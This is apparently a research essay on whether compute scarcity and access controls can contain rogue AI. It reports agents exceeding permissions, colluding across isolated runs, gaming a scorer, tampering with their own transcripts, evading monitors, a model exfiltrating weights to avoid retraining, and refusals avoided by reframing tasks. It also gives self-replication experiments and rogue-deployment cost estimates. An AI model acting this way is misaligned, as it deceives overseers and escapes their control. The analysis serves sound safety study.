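His worry about these models and his view of escaped AI both follow from how much compute the developers have. At the prices used earlier, renting one percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost nearly $300 million a year. Escaped AIs would have to earn or steal that money and spend it unnoticed. A misaligned model inside OpenAI would only have to divert the chips, or do harm with the ones it had been given. So the figures that make rogue AI look weak are much less reassuring if the danger comes from the developers' own models.

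Another participant in the 2024 exchange objected that Ngo was assuming incredible stupidity on the part of humans. The participant argued that developers could avoid giving misaligned models sensitive work, and that somebody would still have to deal with the escaped ones. The objection is partly right, since escaped models would still be a danger even if misaligned models doing sensitive work were a larger one. But developers can keep misaligned models away from sensitive work only if they can tell which models are misaligned.

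Hjalmar Wijk suggested that an AI without the security skills to avoid being shut down would probably not be a threat. Ryan Greenblatt replied that a developer might give the same AI wide access to the developer's internal systems, with few controls. Wijk agreed and limited his claim to AIs operating on their own. An AI could therefore fail every test of self-copying and still be dangerous when used inside the company that developed it.

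A superhuman AI might be able to beat most access controls. It could forge documents for an identity check, persuade an employee to approve an account, or break into the software that monitors customers. It would still need chips, though. The first superhuman AI is likely to start out in a developer's data center, where customer checks don't apply, because escaped AIs could hardly train a frontier model in secret.

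### Which paths go through a provider's checks

In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Buck Shlegeris separates AI catastrophes by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", a running copy of a model without its developer's usual safety measures. In catastrophes without a rogue deployment, the safety measures were in place all along but failed to catch the problem. In the others, a failure first let the AI run without those measures, and the unmonitored AI then caused the catastrophe.

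A rogue deployment can be external (on hardware the developer does not control) or internal (in the developer's own data center). There are four main paths to such a deployment, depending on where the AI runs and how it could get hardware.

| Path | Where the AI runs | What a customer check could do |
|---|---|---|
| External, on rented or bought chips | At a cloud provider or on the AI's own hardware | Refuse the customer or cut it off |
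| External, on hacked machines | On a stranger's hardware | Very little, because the owner is already approved |
| Internal rogue deployment | In the developer's data center | Nothing, because nobody opens an account |
| No rogue deployment | Wherever the developer or a customer put it | Nothing, unless the customer is suspicious |

A cloud provider's checks are useful only against the first path. Many developers rent their data centers, so a cloud provider may well be hosting an internal rogue deployment too, but its records would list the developer as the customer.

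Shlegeris thinks people underrate the risk that an AI will run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the developer's own systems. Causing a catastrophe is hard, and unless an AI is wildly superhuman, it will have to take many actions to do so. If the developer is monitoring the AI, each action is another chance to catch it. Starting an unmonitored copy is comparatively easy. Shlegeris estimates that an AI doing research with direct access to its own weights might manage it with about twenty lines of simple code. Copying the weights out of the developer's systems may be harder, because the weights are a very large file and the developer can limit how much data leaves.

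He also describes catastrophes that need no rogue deployment. A widely used AI companion might slowly manipulate public opinion, or an AI might put carefully chosen errors into intelligence reports that help start a foolish war. An AI might also sabotage safety research, leaving its developer with false confidence in a dangerous model. He suspects that most such schemes would take many actions, giving the developer many chances to notice. The most compelling exception he had heard was an AI corrupting the training of its successor, which might take only a few actions.

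### What METR found inside four companies

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR examined how close AI agents had come to the internal path. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they themselves used AI agents. METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

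METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

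The motive was fairly mundane. Agents routinely cheated or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks, and extra compute would help them finish. Wiblin (2026), presenting the findings for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a model that had to use another AI for its task, through an account that had run out of credit. The model searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

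David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. He found that the usual way of setting up long-running jobs could let an AI start one that nobody was watching, with enough compute for about one copy of a frontier model. He could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But he expected a real AI to get caught within days, or weeks at most, because doing anything important would take so many steps. Anthropic's best internal models also did little better than chance when METR asked them to distinguish 16 strategies for evading monitoring that worked from 16 that did not.

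The same models seem to have been even further from surviving outside a company. Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, earned nothing in four attempts. An AI like that could not pay for its own compute, but inside a company it would not need to. This is good evidence that authorised compute is the easier place to begin. It is weaker evidence about takeover, since one copy that lasts a few days is very far from N*. The limits METR found may also no longer hold, because it studied models from early 2026 and developers have since built more capable ones.

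### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a much larger group of agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

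OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 700 joined the attack, and METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had started the agents in its own research environment, for a test it had approved. The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to OpenAI's technical report, but the model itself appears to have stayed on hardware that OpenAI controlled. At least part of the research environment was in a public cloud, and an identity check by the cloud provider would have shown that the customer was OpenAI.

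Checks at the other companies would not have helped much either. The agents got into Hugging Face with login details that users had accidentally exposed online. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. The agents didn't sign up for an account in either case, so an identity check at sign-up would not have caught them. Withdrawing the exposed login details or putting a password on the application would have made the attack harder, but those are ordinary security measures.

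OpenAI had launched every one of the agents, so they were not an internal rogue deployment in the usual sense. The incident is closer to Shlegeris's category of catastrophes without a rogue deployment, although OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. The company says the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. In this case, somebody needed to watch what the agents did, but OpenAI connected them to the attack only on 20 July, a week after it ended.

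OpenAI found that the agents had pooled work and computing power across runs that were supposed to be separate, so a compute limit on each run would not have limited the group.

The UK's AI Security Institute has had similar trouble to OpenAI. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organisations while the institute was testing them. Among other things, the models tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project. Any identity check would have approved the institute, because it is a government body.

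### What accounting for chips could add

Access controls could apply to developers as well as their customers. A developer could keep a record of every chip it has and match each hour of use to a job that a named person approved. Any use without a matching job would be suspicious. The US export rules do not require this, but it would check who uses compute and for what, and it would directly target internal rogue deployments.

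METR's evidence suggests that such records would help. An AI trying to hide inside a company already has to avoid leaving traces in cloud logs and billing records, and a developer that finds a rogue deployment knows which building it is in. Shlegeris points out that the developer can shut down the whole data center if it has to.

Small deployments would be much harder to find. A developer that could account for 99.9 percent of a million chips would still have a thousand unaccounted for. Shlegeris thinks that as few as ten chips for one hour might let an AI take thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a more lasting foothold. A million chips provide 24 million chip-hours a day, so ten chip-hours would be one part in 2.4 million of the daily total. OpenAI's response in July also suggests that developers can lose track of which models they are running. On 23 July, staff reported that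 they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but six days later they found another version still in use.

The AI might also be able to change the records. METR found that the July agents had tried hard to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of those it examined. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Accounting would be more trustworthy if it included measurements the AI could not reach, such as electricity readings taken by someone outside the company. But even perfect accounting would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because every chip involved was running an approved job.

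Controls on outside compute have a different use here: they preserve the developer's ability to switch off its own models. OpenAI could end the July activity by stopping its tests and locking away the weights. If the agents had first copied the model to rented servers, OpenAI would have had to find those servers and persuade somebody else to turn them off. A cloud provider that refused to rent to the agents would have kept the model inside the data center. Someone who thinks the main danger is internal therefore still has a good reason to want such controls, although they do nothing about harm that an AI does before anyone decides to switch it off.

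### Where each side expects controls to work

Supporters of the scarcity view expect access controls to work on escaped AIs that can earn money and rent servers, as long as they are at most slightly more capable than humans. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and others who expect only a delay would put the useful range lower. They think controls help most while an AI can copy itself but is still bad at hiding and adapting, and that an AI that has mastered both probably can't be brought back under control.

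Ngo's two exceptions limit the range of systems that access controls cover. One excludes systems with superhuman ability, and the other excludes any misaligned model running on authorised compute, even one of quite modest ability.

Different controls may stop working at different levels of AI capability, since AI does not improve at everything equally. In early 2026, METR found that agents were strong at programming and at finding software vulnerabilities, but much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. Passing as a legitimate business for months takes a lot of both, so an identity check might keep working against an AI that could already defeat a provider's software. But an AI that could hack into a data center and use its chips would not need to pass as a customer. The practical limit therefore depends on which skill AI acquires first, and hacking appears to be well ahead.

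## How much hardware a rogue copy needs and what experiments show

An AI that can hack might take over chips instead of renting them. A small open-weight model runs on one data-center chip, while a very large one might need 160. In tests by two research groups in 2026, AI agents spread small models by breaking into other computers, which the researchers had made easy to break into.

### A small model

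Memory sets the minimum hardware a rogue copy needs. To run a model at a useful speed, a chip must hold the model's weights in its own memory. Each weight, also called a parameter, usually takes up one or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 27 to 54 GB. The H100 and the larger version of its predecessor, the A100, each have 80 GB, which leaves room for the text the model is working on.

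Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, used models of about this size in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). They ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single A100, which they say rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has about 119 GB of weights and needed two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

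Current prices fit those ranges. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives a list price of $1.35 an hour for an A100 in October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 for an H100 that month, well above what customers paid. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 price at $2.95 by late November. At that rate, an H100 costs about $26,000 a year, about 50% more than Dwarkesh Patel's estimate implied. A population with 10,000 of them would pay nearly $260 million a year instead of $170 million.

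Even a customer with money cannot always get a chip. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s, which customers can rent without a long contract, as sold out from February to April 2026. The shortage has since eased, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

### A very large model

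The leading developers do not publish the size of their best models. In the 2024 exchange on self-copying AI, Hjalmar Wijk assumed a model with 10 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, or 10 TB of weights. He calculated whether it could run on ordinary rented servers joined by a fairly ordinary network connection.

1. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of chip memory, so the weights alone would fill almost 16 servers. Wijk assumed 20, which leaves 2.8 TB for the text the model is working on.
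2. Each server holds a twentieth of the model. It does its part of the calculation for one token (a word or piece of a word) and sends an intermediate result to the next server. In Wijk's model this result is a list of 32,768 numbers, which takes up about 32 kB.
3. A link that carries 1 GB a second can send 32 kB about 30,000 times a second. The whole group of servers therefore cannot produce more than about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk was unsure how much of the link's capacity would be usable, so he halved this to 15,000.
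4. He assumed that each token uses only a quarter of the parameters, as in many current designs. That makes 2.5 trillion parameters and, at two operations each, 5 trillion operations per token. Each server does a twentieth of them, or 250 billion.
5. At 15,000 tokens a second, each server performs 3.75 × 10^15 operations a second. Eight H100s can do about 16 × 10^15 at this precision, so the chips would run at 20 to 25 percent of their capacity.

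Wijk considered the link borderline and thought the setup would probably work, though this wasn't obvious. A model that used a smaller share of its parameters for each token would use the hardware less efficiently, because it would do less computation but send just as much data. Another participant pointed out that the weights might take only 5 TB if the AI stored each in half a byte. The model would then fit on 8 to 12 servers, though storing weights this way usually reduces its quality.

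The estimate works best if the servers are close together. If they were scattered around the world, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between one and the next, the model would need a second to produce each token, because every token has to pass through all 20 servers. It could still reach 15,000 tokens a second in total by working on 15,000 texts at once, but then each text would get less than 200 MB of the spare memory, which is probably too little for long tasks. Over home internet with an upload speed of 100 megabits a second, the whole group could produce at most about 380 tokens a second.

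### What a copy would have to earn

The table applies the October price for the A100 and the late November price for the H100.

| Model | Hardware | Rent per hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1.35 | $32 | $12,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $5.90 | $142 | $52,000 |
| 10 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 96 H100s (12 servers) | $283 | $6,800 | $2.5 million |
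| 10 trillion parameters, one byte each | 160 H100s (20 servers) | $472 | $11,300 | $4.1 million |

Newer chips would reduce the number of servers needed but not the cost. Sixty-four of Nvidia's B200s have nearly as much memory as 160 H100s, and they would cost $609 an hour at the late November price of $9.52 an hour each.

The smallest copy could pay its rent by working four and a half hours a day at the US federal minimum wage. The largest needs the revenue of a small company, but it also does far more work, because one running model can handle many tasks at once. If each task used 50 tokens a second, 15,000 tokens a second would be enough for 300 tasks, and each would have to bring in only about $1.60 an hour. However, the AI would need 300 paying tasks almost from the first hour, or enough savings to cover the rent while it looked for them.

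There is little sign that AI could do this in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to earn any income with $5,000, which would have paid for one A100 for five months or Wijk's 20 servers for less than 11 hours.

None of this hardware is large by the standards of export law. Wijk's 160 chips are about a fifth of the roughly 760 H100s at which the US rule of November 2026 begins to apply. The participant in the 2024 exchange who rented three eight-chip servers without an identity check had 24 chips, enough to run 12 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B but less than a sixth of what Wijk's model needs.

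### What models could do in 2025

RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, was the most detailed early attempt to measure these abilities. It tested whether models could obtain money and compute, copy weights out of a developer's servers, get a model running on new hardware, and keep it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The scoring was generous because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeded on 7 percent of its attempts at each task would have scored just over 50 percent.

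Models could already rent servers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would reliably keep running. The institute tested each ability separately, so its results don't show how often a model would complete the whole process. If copying takes four steps and a model has a 50 percent chance at each, it will complete all four about 6 percent of the time. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

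Progress since then has been fast. Air and colleagues cite the institute's finding that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Their own experiment and the worm study then combined the steps. In both, the AI got its hardware by hacking and never had to open an account, so neither tested identity checks, the obstacle that matters most for access controls. Newer models are probably better at passing these checks, but the 2026 experiments do not show how much better.

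Two leading developers have given this ability less weight in their safety policies. OpenAI now treats it as a subject for research, so it no longer holds up a release. In 2026, Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards.

### Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues gave an AI agent one computer and set up a second that ran a website with a planted security flaw. They instructed the agent to break into the second computer and install a working copy of a model there, then left it alone. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered questions. The success rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused.

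| Agent | Model it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
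| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

The GPT and Claude models run on company servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead. The 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could install another company's model, not whether it could copy itself.

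If refusals count as failures, some of the success rates are much lower, at 7 percent for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 15 percent for GPT-5.4. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. An AI trying to copy itself would presumably not refuse.

Claude improved almost entirely at the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Opus 4.6 was better at moving large files, installing software and getting a model running, which is ordinary technical work that customers want AI to do. Developers would find it hard to train models for that work without also giving them the ability to copy themselves.

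A new copy could also make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent when that copy attacked a second target, and 6 percent at a third. The chance of succeeding at all three on the first try would be about 0.1 percent. A real rogue AI could keep trying after a failure, so this figure understates the chance of a chain of copies.

Air and colleagues then ran one chain on four rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first computer. It broke into the second and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third computer, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Renting the four computers for that long would cost about $19 at current prices.

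That is less than an hour per copy. If every copy made another each hour and none were lost, one copy would become nearly 17 million in a day, roughly one for every H100-equivalent operating worldwide at the end of 2025. A rogue population would run out of computers it could break into long before then, so copying speed is unlikely to limit its growth.

Finding suitable targets was the only step the experiment did for the agent. Each target had a simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details for the whole computer stored where the agent could find them, which is rare on real websites. Each also had a chip with enough memory, and the agent knew each target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with such chips, but they did not test whether an AI could do this.

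Palisade also did not test whether an AI would try to copy itself without being told to. The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues describe, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 percent. Current models may have no lasting tendency to spread, but a person who wanted to release a self-copying AI could instruct it to copy itself, as Palisade did.

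### A worm that finds its own chips

In June 2026 Guan and colleagues, a group led by University of Toronto researchers, published a test on a whole network. They built a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that used an open-weight model from 2025 to plan its attacks. The model fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory, and the worm is designed to install it on any captured computer with such a chip. Other captured computers send their queries to the ones running the model, so even a printer can take part.

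The test network had 33 simulated machines, including office computers, servers and internet-connected devices. Five represented machines with suitable chips. The researchers released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average, it took full control of 23 machines and started copies of itself on 20. In two runs, the copies reached a seventh generation.

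Guan and colleagues had only 30 chips, so in these runs they ran the model for all 15 networks on a shared pool of those chips instead of on the infected machines. They acknowledge that the pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single chip. In a separate test on machines with real chips, the worm got both the model and a new copy of itself running in 22 of 32 attempts. Together, these results make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but the researchers did not run one from start to finish on captured chips.

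Such a worm needs little compute. The pool had 30 chips for 15 networks, an average of two per network, which was enough to direct attacks from about 20 infected machines and would cost a few dollars an hour to rent.

The worm was much slower than Palisade's chain and took about five days to reach half of the network. It had to find its own targets and identify each one's vulnerabilities, and only about a third of its 954 attacks produced a new copy. It kept spreading because other copies could try again where one had failed. It could also exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training. Three machines had such flaws, and given the published descriptions, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

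Conditions again favoured the attacker. Every machine had at least one known weakness and could reach all the others, and nobody was defending the network. The researchers had also written tools to help the model install copies. But they deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and the model was already well behind the best open-weight models of 2026.

Checks at the point of sale would come too late to stop a rogue population that spread like this, because the machines already have approved owners. A higher rental price would make no difference to it, or would make hijacking more attractive than renting. The owner is best placed to notice, and might see that a chip is busy when it should be idle. A seller could help only by setting security conditions, such as requiring buyers to monitor how their chips are used.

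How far a worm could spread depends on how many suitable chips are poorly secured. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that 15 to 20 million data-center chips shipped over four years, most with enough memory for their model. Ten thousand copies would need less than 0.1 percent of these. But most of the world's AI compute belongs to a few very large companies, which have security teams. Air and colleagues also note that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those few are poorly secured.

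### Whether the largest models could spread this way

Security researchers who take AI worms seriously still doubt that a worm could carry a frontier model. Guan and colleagues chose a small model because they think frontier models need too much hardware for a worm that has to run itself. Air and colleagues make a weaker claim, that a rogue frontier model would face an additional barrier because it would need much more hardware and perhaps specialised equipment.

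Wijk's figures support them. Copying 119 GB over a link of 1 GB a second takes two minutes, while copying 10 TB takes nearly three hours and is far more likely to attract attention. To run the 10 TB copy, the AI would need 20 eight-chip servers with fast connections between them. Few organisations own that many, and those that do would probably notice the loss of equipment that rents for $11,300 a day. Capturing 160 separate computers with one chip each would avoid the need for a single large victim, but each token would have to pass through many more machines.

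A rogue frontier model would therefore have a stronger reason to rent, so access controls are more useful against it than against a small model. It needs dozens of chips at once, preferably in the same building. A provider could require a thorough identity check from anyone renting 64 or more linked H100s, which is about the fewest that could hold Wijk's model in compressed form. Most small customers would not be affected. The AI could stay under the limit by splitting its order among several providers, but communication delays between sites would slow it down.

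A rogue AI might also move to a new server without copying its weights. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. About 50 KB of text files, which hold an agent's personality and instructions, distinguish it from other such agents. These files are less than a millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's weights, and copying them to a new server takes about a second. If the agent used a model hosted by a company, the new server would not need an AI chip, so checks on chip rentals would not affect it. The company could still stop the agent by closing the account it used to access the model.

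## Whether scarcity lasts as AI gets cheaper and chips multiply

The rents and chip counts given so far are for 2025 and 2026. The world's supply of AI chips is growing fast, and developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less hardware. A rogue AI population that can afford to run 100 copies this year might be able to run 1,000 next year on the same income.

Compute is absolutely scarce for a rogue AI population if the hardware it can reach cannot run a dangerous number of copies. It is relatively scarce if the population has far less of it than developers and defenders have. Suppose a rogue population grows from 100 copies to 10,000 while the developers' population grows from 10 million to a billion. If 10,000 copies are dangerous, compute is no longer absolutely scarce for the rogue population, but it is still relatively scarce because the developers' copies outnumber the rogue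 ones 100,000 to one.

Ngo's argument was mostly about relative scarcity. Keeping a population below N* forever takes either lasting absolute scarcity or an N* that keeps rising.

### Turning a limit into a delay

Suppose the compute ceiling (the largest number of copies that the hardware within reach can run) is K today and grows by a factor g each year. It grows because there are more chips and because each chip can run more copies. After t years it is K × g^t. If controls cut the reachable hardware by a factor F, the ceiling is K × g^t / F instead. It gets back to K when g^t equals F, which takes

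t = ln F / ln g years.

The two ceilings stay this far apart in time as they grow, so the delay is the same whatever N* is.

Made-up growth rates show how much g matters. If controls cut reachable hardware tenfold and the ceiling grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, g is 2.5 and the delay is about 2.5 years. If the number of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and each chip can run three times as many copies every year, g is 7.5 and the delay is about 1.1 years. If neither grows, g is 1 and the limit is permanent.

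The delay grows with the logarithm of F, so stricter controls bring diminishing returns. A hundredfold cut delays a takeover only twice as long as a tenfold cut, but it requires blocking 99 percent of the hardware instead of 90. Perfect checks at the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute would leave about 29 percent of the world's total within reach, so F would be about 3.4. With g at 7.5, the delay would be seven months.

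The formula assumes that F stays the same and that the population is large enough for the ceiling to hold it back.

### More chips, and more copies per chip

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Supply is still growing very quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in a single quarter of 2026, an eighth of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

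Those are new sales. The total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the stock's most recent annual growth at 2.6×.

Growth on this scale is expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP, and the largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70 percent a year. They cannot do that for long unless AI transforms the economy. If spending levelled off, better chips would still add computing power. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate (g = 1.4), a tenfold cut would gain nearly seven years. The hardware part of the ceiling could therefore be rising much more slowly within a few years, although it would not stop.

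The number of copies a chip can run depends on its memory as well as its speed. A language model reads its instructions all at once, which mostly takes computation. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must move the weights out of memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and concludes that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. Li's estimate is 4.6 for AI agents, which depend heavily on memory because they work with long texts. A rogue population would benefit fully from this growth only if it could obtain the newest chips.

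Models are also becoming more efficient. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a research post, tries to exclude the effects of better hardware and market competition, and estimates that the efficiency of running models improves by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's 3.4 for hardware gives a g of about 10 to 34.

### What prices show

A population of AI copies that rents its hardware may run out of money long before it runs out of chips. In that case, its maximum size depends on how much each copy costs to run.

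*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

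Zhu (2026) gets a much lower figure in *The Price of Intelligence*. Across 3,208 models from 86 providers, posted prices fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens to reason before answering. Zhu's estimate is sensitive to which tests are included, and leaving out those flagged as contaminated changes it by two-thirds.

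The gap exists partly because Zhu measures prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye look for the best bargain at each date. A rogue AI would presumably look for the best bargain too, but it would have to earn money from open-ended work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argues that the cost of such work, which includes retries and checking, probably falls much more slowly than the cost of answering test questions. Some of the price drop may also come from companies accepting smaller profits, which would not help a population of rogue AIs that runs its own copies.

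| What grows | Factor per year | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing power (Li) | 2.6 | 2.4 years |
| Capacity to run a fixed model (Epoch AI) | 3.4 | 1.9 years |
| Capacity to run agents (Li) | 4.6 | 1.5 years |
| Capacity to run a fixed model, with models also getting more efficient | 10 to 34 | 8 to 12 months |
| Copies a fixed budget buys, at the best price (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 11 months |
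| Copies a fixed budget buys, at market prices (Zhu) | 2.1 | 3.2 years |

A rogue population would probably fall short of the highest figures because it would struggle to get the newest chips and the best closed models. A value of g between 5 and 15 seems reasonable for now, so a tenfold cut in compute would delay the population by about 10 to 17 months.

That range may not last. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 75 a year when a model first reaches it, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. If the decline kept slowing at the same pace, the price would fall only about another twentyfold after those two years and then level off. A hundredfold cut in what a fixed budget could buy would then be permanent for abilities that AI already had two years ago. This extrapolates from two numbers, and a population with growing income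 could escape the limit anyway. It is still the best case here for lasting absolute scarcity, but it applies to old abilities, which are presumably the least dangerous.

Growing demand could also make compute harder for a rogue population to get. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, far faster than the capacity to supply them, and expected a shortage that would push ordinary users onto smaller models. But rental prices fell in the autumn, and Epoch AI also expected small models to match today's best ones soon.

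### Who gains from efficiency

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain why AI can spread to small groups without the largest developers losing their lead. They distinguish two effects of cheaper compute and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given ability costs less to create each year, so more people can create it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability each year, which benefits everyone, including those with the largest budgets.

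In one scenario, three groups each have a constant budget for training models: large investors building the most advanced models, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small projects. The large investors are the first to build a model with some new ability. The companies do so later and the individuals later still, but by then the large investors have built something better.

The access effect gradually reduces absolute scarcity for a rogue AI population. An ability that takes a hundred chips today may take ten in a year or so, and controls that limited the population to ten chips would then no longer prevent it from having that ability. The performance effect preserves relative scarcity, because developers also get more from their chips.

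*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027, given the limited supply of high-bandwidth memory. An agent here is one working session, and a single copy of a model can run many at once. The paper's figures for working hours imply about 33 to 167 million agents using today's best models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper one. If a rogue population had 0.06 percent of this hardware, the same share that 10,000 H100-equivalents made up at the end of 2025, it could run roughly 20,000 to 100,000 of the best agents, or 1.2 million of the cheaper ones. That constant share would give it as many workers as a large company, or even a large city.

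If N* is fixed, a tenfold cut delays the population from reaching it, and the delay shrinks as g rises. But when defenders' own compute grows just as fast as the population's, the cut leaves the population with a tenth of the share it would otherwise have had for as long as the controls hold, however quickly AI gets cheaper.

Relative scarcity keeps a population from taking over only if N* rises as defenders get stronger. If N* grows by a factor n each year, the delay from an F-fold cut becomes ln F / ln (g/n) years. If the ceiling grows 7.5-fold a year (g = 7.5) and N* grows fivefold, the delay from a tenfold cut would be nearly six years. If N* kept pace with the ceiling, the limit would be permanent. Pilz and colleagues give reasons to doubt that N* will always keep pace. Some uses of AI may favour the attacker. For example, even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure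 for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker model. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if further improvements to models stop making much practical difference, though the leaders could still run many more copies for defence.

Pilz and colleagues assume constant budgets, which probably understates the developers' lead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's compute has grown. If world compute tripled each year and rogue AIs kept a constant share of it, their compute would fall by a quarter each year relative to OpenAI's. This relative decline can continue only until the developers hold most of the world's chips.

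### The lag of open-weight models

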